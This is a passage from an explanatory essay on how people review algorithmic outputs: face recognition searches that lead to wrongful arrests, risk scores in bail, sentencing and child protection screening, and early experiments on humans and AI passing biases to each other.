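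An officer or a trained image examiner reviews such a list and picks one person or nobody to pursue. A detective may then hold a photo line-up, showing a witness the suspect's photograph along with those of several people who have no connection to the crime. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective can describe the evidence to a judge and ask for an arrest warrant.

The examiner, the detective and the witness all compare faces, as the software did, so their checks are less independent than they look. The judge knows only what the detective writes down. Many of the police complaints that the Post reviewed did not mention how police had connected the suspect to the crime. In the St. Louis case, police wrote only that the suspect "has been identified".

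### Why witnesses pick look-alikes

If the culprit's photograph is in the database, a good face recognition algorithm will probably rank it near the top. If it isn't, the top results will be the innocent people who look most like the culprit, and the larger the database, the closer the resemblance will be. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness. A suspect police find through a tip or a number plate will hardly ever be one of these lookalikes, but a database of ten million faces will contain about a hundred of them.

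People are good at recognising familiar faces but poor at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. A witness viewing a line-up that includes a look-alike 

faces the hardest version of this second task. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people could not tell them apart, and that witnesses will of course pick him.

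An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. She picks an innocent suspect 5% of the time if police found him in a way unrelated to his looks, and 40% of the time if he is a look-alike from a face search. Before the line-up, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. For a face search, this would be true if the culprit were in the database half the time and always came first when he was. To find the odds of guilt after the witness has picked him, multiply the odds before the line-up by the ratio of the two chances of a pick:

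Suspect found by other means: 1 × 60/5 = 12, or a 92% probability of guilt

Suspect found by face search: 1 × 60/40 = 1.5, or a 60% probability of guilt

| Probability of guilt before the line-up | After a pick, if police found the suspect by other means | After a pick, if police found him by face search |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 27% |
| 50% | 92% | 60% |
| 80% | 98% | 86% |

A witness may be as sincere and confident after a face search as in an ordinary line-up, but her choice means less because she is responding to the same resemblance that put the suspect in the line-up. A detective who counts the search and the line-up as two pieces of evidence makes the same mistake as the radiologist who counted one shadow twice. In the formula for passed errors, the line-up's conditional miss rate is 40%, compared with the 5% that police might expect from ordinary line-ups.

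Evidence that has nothing to do with the suspect's face avoids this problem. Suppose phone records place him near the scene, which is ten times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The odds of guilt then rise from 1.5 after the line-up to 15, a probability of 94%.

### Choosing from a candidate list

The 40% in the example is made up, but experiments confirm that people do badly at matching faces that an algorithm has selected. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues reproduced a check that Australian passport officers use to catch fraud. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant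 or say that none of the faces matched.

Untrained participants, mostly students, were right on 47.6% of the lists. Passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right on 48.1%, and those with more years in the job did no better than newer ones, so experience apparently did not improve accuracy. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%. Specialist examiners, who had more training and compared faces in detail in suspected fraud cases, were right on 69.1%. They missed the applicant as often as the others did but were less likely to choose a wrong face, the error that matters most for an innocent suspect. Only seven specialists took part, however, and it is unclear from the experiment whether training or natural ability made them better.

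Some of the difficulty came from ageing, since the older photographs of adults had been taken almost ten years earlier on average. But ageing cannot explain the mistakes on lists without the applicant, which were also common. White and colleagues conclude that the software had found strangers who were easier to confuse with the applicant than the faces researchers picked from small collections for earlier experiments. This could also explain why participants did slightly better on applicants who were not white (52.3% against 48.1%), contrary to most earlier research. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and could probably find closer look-alikes for white applicants.

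Police examiners may have much longer than the 18 seconds in this test, which could make them more accurate. But they usually have a worse image than a passport photograph, which could make them less accurate. White and colleagues point out that the US government's standard tests of face recognition software leave out the person who reviews the results. In one of these tests, the software from the passport experiment put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. If the reviewer is wrong half the time, the accuracy of the whole system is closer to 45%.

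### How a stated match changes what people see

A detective or witness often knows, or can guess, that somebody has already identified the suspect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of this knowledge on 376 volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 who failed a simple check. The volunteers looked at 12 difficult pairs of faces and rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

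Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible effects. Let H be the share of true matches that people accept, F the share of false matches that they accept, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here d′ measures how well people can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and c measures how much similarity they require before they say "same person".

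| Label | True matches accepted (H) | False matches accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity (d′), so people could still see the differences between the faces. They changed the response criterion (c), so people accepted a weaker resemblance when the label said "same person". Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the extra false matches came with a few more true ones. For police the two do not cancel out, because a search only proposes matches and so systematically biases people towards accepting the suspect.

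Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. So hiding the software's role from a witness may not help if a detective's behaviour still reveals who the suspect is. In the St. Louis case, the guard had a brain injury and told police he remembered very little. According to the Post, he first pointed to another man and put the photograph of the suspect, Christopher Gatlin, on the discard pile. A detective kept asking questions until he chose Gatlin, then told him to circle the photograph and sign it. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly for cutting off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge later threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges.

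Newer experiments mostly find the same influence and show what makes it stronger. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when masks made the faces harder to compare. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports more reliance when people have to hurry, and describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed the labels even after being told to ignore them. The influence can also be useful. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), an algorithm helped people notice rare impostors, whom they tend to miss when nearly every pair is genuine. But the paper concludes from earlier research that people and algorithms together fall well short of what they could achieve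 if each corrected the other's mistakes.

### Combining separate judgements

People and algorithms do better when neither sees the other's answer first. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave the same difficult pairs of faces to forensic examiners, super-recognisers (people with a natural talent for identifying faces), students, other groups and four algorithms. According to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the researchers used algorithms and earlier human results to choose hard pairs.

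The newest algorithm scored higher than the median examiner. Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings, which each examiner had made without seeing anyone else's. Several examiners together were much more accurate than one alone. One examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than either alone, and better than two examiners combined. This complementarity suggests that the examiner's and the algorithm's mistakes overlapped less than two examiners' mistakes did.

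A 2023 study, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gives a possible reason. Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms were about equally accurate on a hard forensic test but worked differently. Examiners were slow and careful, while super-recognisers were quick and confident, and leaned towards answering "same person".

A police department could copy this arrangement by asking an examiner to rate the camera image against several photographs without knowing which one the software ranked first. The gain would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because Phillips and colleagues gave people and algorithms a fixed set of pairs, whereas in a search the algorithm has already picked the faces it scores as most similar from the whole database. An innocent candidate is on the list because the algorithm gave him a high score, so adding that score to the examiner's judgement would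 count it twice. The examiner's judgement would still be useful, but only as an opinion about how alike the faces look.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018, a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit, and police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for it. The best account of the case is *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU represented Williams, so this is his side's account, but it draws on police documents and sworn testimony from the lawsuit.

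Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, who ran the search. The possible matches included an old photograph of Williams from an expired driving licence. According to the Post, the software had returned hundreds of photographs, and a trained state examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked his. She later testified that his lips, his cheeks and the way his facial hair grew were among the details that convinced her. These details may have been similar, but she had picked the face that seemed closest from hundreds that already resembled the thief's, so similar details were to be expected even if everyone pictured was innocent.

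Police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a contractor who worked in loss prevention for Shinola. She had not been in the shop on the day of the theft and had only watched the same poor video, but she picked Williams. The software, the examiner and the contractor had all compared his face with the same recording, so the line-up did not add an eyewitness's memory of the thief. The detective who applied for a warrant left out information that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the search and the line-up were.

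In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours. He had been nowhere near the shop at the time of the theft. His arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face recognition match, though later reports revealed earlier cases.

Williams sued in 2021, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the old practice "a rigged lineup". Under the settlement, police who find a suspect through a face search need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime before they can hold a line-up. Even if a witness then picks the suspect, the search and the line-up together are never enough for a warrant. The detective must document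 other grounds, and two supervisors must sign off.

Some of the other rules limit influence on the witness. The line-up must use a different photograph from the one the search returned, and police may not tell the witness that software identified anyone. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, which discourages them from choosing the closest face in the set. These rules should reduce mistakes, but a look-alike usually still resembles the culprit in another photograph. The requirement for independent evidence addresses that problem directly.

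Investigators must also record how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up in the search. If the software finds an old picture of a man but none of his newer ones, the match may depend on a quirk of one image. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. Detroit also had to audit all cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get a warrant.

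Detroit police used face recognition nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The tighter rules may have stopped only careless searches, or they may also have made detectives give up on useful ones, and we can't tell which from the number of searches.

### Known cases and missing corroboration

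American police are known to have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after false face recognition matches. Yu and Wessler list 14 of them in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, and two more cases appeared in the news in autumn 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) covers a man in Jacksonville whom Payne calls "Nick". *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud.

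At least seven of the 14 cases that Yu and Wessler list involved line-ups. In others, an officer only compared the photographs and thought they matched. Police often ignored evidence that would have cleared the person they arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect in the video. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were looking for. In New Jersey, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody other than Nijeer Parks. Checking such evidence is valuable because a person's height or fingerprints have little to do with why the software rated his face as similar.

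Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for crimes in a state she had never visited, after investigators passed on a mistaken face recognition match. A bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first investigation. By then the match looked like a police finding, and nothing in the message would have prompted anyone to question the software.

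The Post identified 75 departments that use face recognition and obtained records from 40. The records from 17 were too vague to show whether police had corroborated the results. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. One report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". These figures count departments, so they don't show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence. An arrest without corroboration is also not necessarily mistaken. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty.

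Written policies have not been enough to prevent mistaken arrests. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police also had a rule against treating a match as an identification. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. The detective has not yet gone to trial, but the ruling means that officers who ignore such a policy may be personally liable.

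The known errors also affect some groups more than others. Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people the Post counted in January 2025 were Black. In federal tests in 2019, some algorithms misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they did white men. An innocent person can become a false match only if his photograph is in the database being searched. Searching mug shots therefore puts the risk of a false match entirely on people police have arrested before, including those whose charges were dropped.

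The eighth person, Jason Vernau, is white. The software correctly identified him in a video from a Miami bank, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of the fraud. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped him, but checking the time of the transaction would have.

### The case for face searches and the missing error rate

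Police value face recognition because it can give them a name when they have no other lead. The Post reports that they credit it with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Investigators of the attack also gathered much other evidence, such as phone locations and social media posts, and prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions. In Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*, New York police call the technology an "important tool" and say they do not use it to establish grounds for an arrest.

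This is a good argument for using searches to generate leads. If a detective checks a false lead against an alibi and drops it, the harm to the innocent person may be small. Other methods also produce errors. More than a quarter of American exonerations since 1989 (986) involved a mistaken witness identification, and most of those had nothing to do with face recognition. A fair assessment would compare investigations that use face searches with similar ones that rely on tips and witnesses. The look-alike effect is a reason not to treat a line-up as confirmation of a search, but police can still use searches without doing that.

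Nobody knows how often searches lead to mistakes. Tests of the software usually use clear photographs, on which it is now almost perfect. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that no independent test has measured accuracy as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Few departments keep records of their searches, and when the Post investigated, only seven states had a law explicitly requiring police to disclose them. A defendant may therefore never learn that a search led to his arrest, and if an innocent person pleads guilty, the case would appear in the records as a success.

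The known cases are not enough to work out how often face recognition searches lead to wrongful arrests. New York's police ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without review by a supervisor, according to reporting by the news site Patch that is summarised in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). Yu and Wessler list one wrongful arrest there that year. A rate of one in 26,000 should not be reassuring, since most searches may never have led to an arrest, and the one known mistake came to light because Trevis Williams could show that he was the wrong man.

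A department could measure part of the error rate by running searches on poor camera images of volunteers, only some of whom have photographs in the database, and recording whom its examiners choose. The searches for absent volunteers would matter most, because anyone an examiner chose would be an innocent look-alike. To estimate how many wrongful arrests result, the department would also have to follow real searches to the end of each case and check the outcomes against evidence other than faces.

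## Risk scores and human discretion in bail and child protection

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which a formula calculates mostly from the person's criminal record. Unlike a face search, a risk score concerns somebody who is already in front of the judge. The judge may ignore the score, and so can correct a bad one. But judges who override scores selectively can introduce a bias into the final decisions that the score alone would not have produced.

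The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in Dane County, Wisconsin. It estimates the risk that a released person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The first two risks get a score with six levels, and the third gets a yes-or-no flag. A second formula combines these results with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate. It then recommends either a signature bond, which requires no payment, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail.

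A risk score that leaves out race can still be racially biased if it uses criminal records, because those depend partly on whom the police stop and arrest. People who override the scores can increase or reduce any bias in them.

### How equal scores can lead to unequal detention

Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the two groups have identical scores. The tool recommends detention for 40% of each group and release for the other 60%. The judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they override 10% of the release recommendations in group A and 25% in group B. If h is the share with a detention recommendation and o is the override rate for the rest, the share in detention is h + (1 − h) × o:

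Group A: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46%

Group B: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

The gap of nine points comes entirely from the overrides, so an audit of the scores would not find it.

A gap in detention rates can also arise when every judge treats the two groups alike. Suppose judges in one county override 10% of release recommendations and judges in another override 25%, regardless of the defendant's group. If 80% of group A live in the first county and 80% of group B in the second, the override rate is 13% for group A and 22% for group B. Judges then detain 47.8% of group A and 53.2% of group B. Retraining judges to treat the groups equally would not close the gap, because they already do.

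Whether such a gap is a mistake depends on the reasons for the overrides. A judge may know that a defendant with a low score has threatened a witness. If such cases were more common in group B, they would justify some of the gap. This is hard to check because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

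### Kentucky's release recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants for risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 the state required judges to consider the scores and began recommending release without money bail for people with low or moderate risk. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reports. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," said Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018).

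The total share released before trial, including people who paid bail, rose only from 63% to 67%, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It would have risen far more if judges had followed the tool. The 2011 law also changed other parts of the justice system, so comparing the years before and after it cannot precisely isolate the effect of the scores. But it is hard to explain why the early gains faded unless judges kept using their discretion much as before.

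In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after the change. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova summarise two reasons in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, as in the two-county example, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues point out in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that, by Albright's account, the joint decisions were more racially unequal than either the judges' earlier decisions or the tool's recommendations.

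The main objection to Albright's comparison is that defendants with the same score can still differ in ways that a judge sees but the score does not reflect. The comparison shows that judges treated people with equal scores differently, but does not by itself prove that they had no good reason. The difference between counties is harder to defend this way, since a defendant's chance of release should not depend on whether the local judges like the tool.

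In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the score. This was possible because Kentucky judges already had scores when the recommendations were introduced, and only some cases came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they follow a recommendation, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a serious crime. So some overrides may reflect a judge's fear of blame more than any knowledge about the defendant.

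### Age and race in Virginia sentencing

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for nonviolent felonies, a policy meant to reduce the prison population. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But overall incarceration did not fall and public safety did not detectably improve, partly because judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways.

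The clearest pattern was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their scores. According to The Washington Informer, the tool adds 13 points for a defendant under 30, but only nine for an older one who has been in prison at least five times. Young people do reoffend more often, but many judges see youth as a reason for mercy. By overriding the scores selectively, they reduced the effect of a slant against young defendants. This also reduced whatever crime prevention the tool could have achieved, but it was not necessarily an error, because the score only predicts reoffending, while a sentence is also supposed to reflect how much a person deserves blame.

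The evidence on race is less clear. Stevenson's summary for a 2021 talk, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, describes racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. The Washington Informer reports that after the state adopted the tool, Black defendants were four percentage points more likely than white defendants to be incarcerated and got sentences 17% longer. Those two figures alone don't show the tool's effect, because a gap may have existed before.

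### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Selectively overriding the score would matter less if judges usually did so for good reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, tests whether they do, using bail decisions in one American city. The data begin in October 2016, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

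The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If only 14 of those would have missed court or committed a crime, the judge's overrides made things worse. Without a fixed release rate, a strict judge would look more accurate just by releasing fewer people. The judge will have detained some of the algorithm's 80, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges release more people than others.

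Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The more successful judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events, though the evidence is only suggestive. The test counts only misconduct, so a judge would score worse for releasing a riskier defendant because the defendant had a sick child at home.

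A companion paper by the same researchers, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's idea that judges use the tool partly to protect themselves from blame.

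The Dane County study by Ben-Michael and colleagues is a randomised trial, so it gives stronger evidence about the effect of showing a judge a recommendation. The judge received the PSA's output in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, and decided the rest without it. For those remaining cases, the researchers recorded what the PSA would have recommended.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
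|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 57% of such cases | 48% of such cases |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% of such cases | 11% of such cases |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the PSA somewhat more often when they saw it, but they still rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail. The overall rate of cash bail barely changed.

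To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. They counted two kinds of mistake, which were giving a signature bond to somebody who then misbehaved and demanding cash from somebody who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But it equals the number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, minus those who received one and did behave well. Random assignment makes the first of these numbers the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other:

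change in mistakes = change in (signature bond and misconduct) − change in (signature bond and no misconduct)

If showing the PSA led to ten more well-behaved people on signature bonds and four more who misbehaved, there would be six fewer mistakes.

There was no significant change in mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The study also estimated that if the court had followed the PSA automatically, it would have required cash bail more often from people who did not need that incentive, with the clearest difference for non-white arrestees. In this county, the judges' overrides probably prevented a bias that the tool alone would have produced.

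This result is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues fixed the release rate, so they tested how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations that the county's formula issued, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judges required it in about 25%. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. In that case, the remedy would be to change the formula's cut-off, which is a decision about how much risk to accept. If needless cash bail does much less harm than misconduct, it is unclear whether the judges' decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations.

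An earlier analysis of the same trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect on racial differences but some evidence of an effect on gender differences. Judges who saw the PSA seemed more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. Gender is not an input to the PSA, so any widening of the gender gap came from how judges used it. Both analyses rely on interim data from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present theirs as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final result.

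*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only a little, if at all.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Human discretion worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody reports that a child may be at risk, hotline workers decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. The original version used county records on the family to predict both whether somebody would report the child again within two years and whether the child would enter foster care in that time. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the family. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and a supervisor had to approve any decision not to.

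For more than a year, a fault gave the tool wrong inputs. For instance, some database queries returned zeros for families that did have a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to see whether workers noticed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it had marked because of the fault. The difference was much larger when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

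These workers avoided many omission errors but were worse at avoiding commission errors. They still investigated most of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked, although a family scoring below 18 can still warrant a visit. Except in the highest range, workers did not clearly discount scores that were too high. The study was retrospective, the fault did not affect cases at random, and most of the errors were small. Correctness was measured against what the tool would have calculated from the right inputs, not against whether a child was really in danger.

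The result was good partly because the fault corrupted only the tool's copy of the data, and workers could look up the correct records themselves. Their errors were therefore unlikely to coincide with the tool's. If the county's own records had been wrong, the workers and the tool would have shared the mistake.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. They assumed it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, which the tool labels high risk. In their original data, this would have meant investigating 71% of reported Black children and 51% of reported white children, a gap of 20 points, compared with nine points in the workers' actual decisions.

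The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
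| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but the finding about accuracy reversed. The tool alone was more accurate than workers using the tool in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The accuracy measure was doubtful anyway, because a decision to investigate can itself lead to the foster care placement that counts as proof of risk.

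The corrected data also weaken the comparison with a cut-off of 15. Cheng and colleagues chose that cut-off partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did. With the corrected data, it would lead to investigations of 58% of all children, while the workers investigated roughly 47% of the Black and white children. Part of the 17.9-point gap may come from investigating more families. But the stricter rule in the last row would lead to far fewer investigations than the workers' decisions did, and the gap would still be larger.

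The first two rows show nearly the same gap before and after the tool arrived, which supports a more modest reading of the result, that workers mainly avoided the larger gap the tool would have produced alone. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use it without people. They compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. The gap in investigations was 10.9 points before the tool, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points.

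Most of that reduction was among high-risk cases, where investigation was usually the default and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Making overrides harder therefore reduced the bias in this part of the system. After the tool was introduced, the share of reports that workers dismissed but that ended in foster care within six months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. The gap seems to have narrowed partly because workers began to investigate dangerous situations in white families that they would previously have overlooked.

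The three researchers disclose that two of them built the tool for the county. Their yearly figures suggest that the overall gap widened again after its initial fall, though the reduction among high-risk cases lasted. They counted reports, whereas Stapleton and colleagues counted children, and they had six and a half years of earlier data instead of 19 months. These differences may explain why they found a larger improvement. The two results are compatible, since people and the tool together can have a smaller gap than either alone.

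An experiment elsewhere supports the same conclusion. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a child protection agency that gave workers access to a risk score in randomly chosen cases. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that it reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Only about 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black, so the finding on race is based on few families.

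### What the hotline workers had

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors to find out how they used the score. The workers had information that the tool lacked, including the allegation itself. In one case, a family received the maximum score of 20 because of its long history with public services. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody, so a home investigation would have achieved nothing. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes another worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to a family's present situation.

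They also had time to look up records and ask colleagues. A caseworker made a recommendation, and a supervisor then reviewed the report, often after discussing it with others in the same room. Bail judges usually decide on the spot, with limited information and little contact with the defendant. A judge who doubts a score therefore has little to go on except the charge and an impression of the person, and stereotypes can easily affect that impression.

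Workers also knew some of the tool's limits. Nine of the 13 said it scored families who used many public services too high and families who could pay for private help too low. Since Black families in the county have more contact with public services, correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race. But the workers' understanding was imperfect, since according to the county, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. Five caseworkers also said they adjusted for racial bias among the people who report families. Such adjustments can go too far, as they did among graders in an experiment covered in the next section.

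The interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last decisions in the data, when the workers had a newer version of the tool, so they may have described habits they developed later. No study has varied information, time and knowledge separately, so we cannot tell which a court would most need to copy. Hotline workers rarely learned what happened to the families afterwards, so feedback is probably not the explanation.

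Experience may have mattered more, since De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that in child abuse hotline screening, less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. If newcomers follow the scores because they never learned to judge a case alone, the hotline will become less able to catch faulty scores as the senior workers leave.

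## Experiments in which people and AI pass biases to each other

People who have always worked with a risk score may come to judge cases in line with it, even when they decide alone. If a developer then trains the next version of the tool on their decisions, any bias they learned from the score goes into the new version. Pedreschi (2025) describes this as a feedback loop, in which people's choices become training data for AI models, which then shape people's later choices. This loop is hard to study in courts and hotlines, because cases differ and the right answer is often unknown. Experimenters can choose tasks with known answers and follow a bias one step at a time.

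### From people to a network and on to other people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 people in total, in which people and AI passed biases to each other. In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Much of this bias came from the early trials, and it shrank with practice.

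The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on the participants' 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad, and it answered "more sad" for 65.3% of them.

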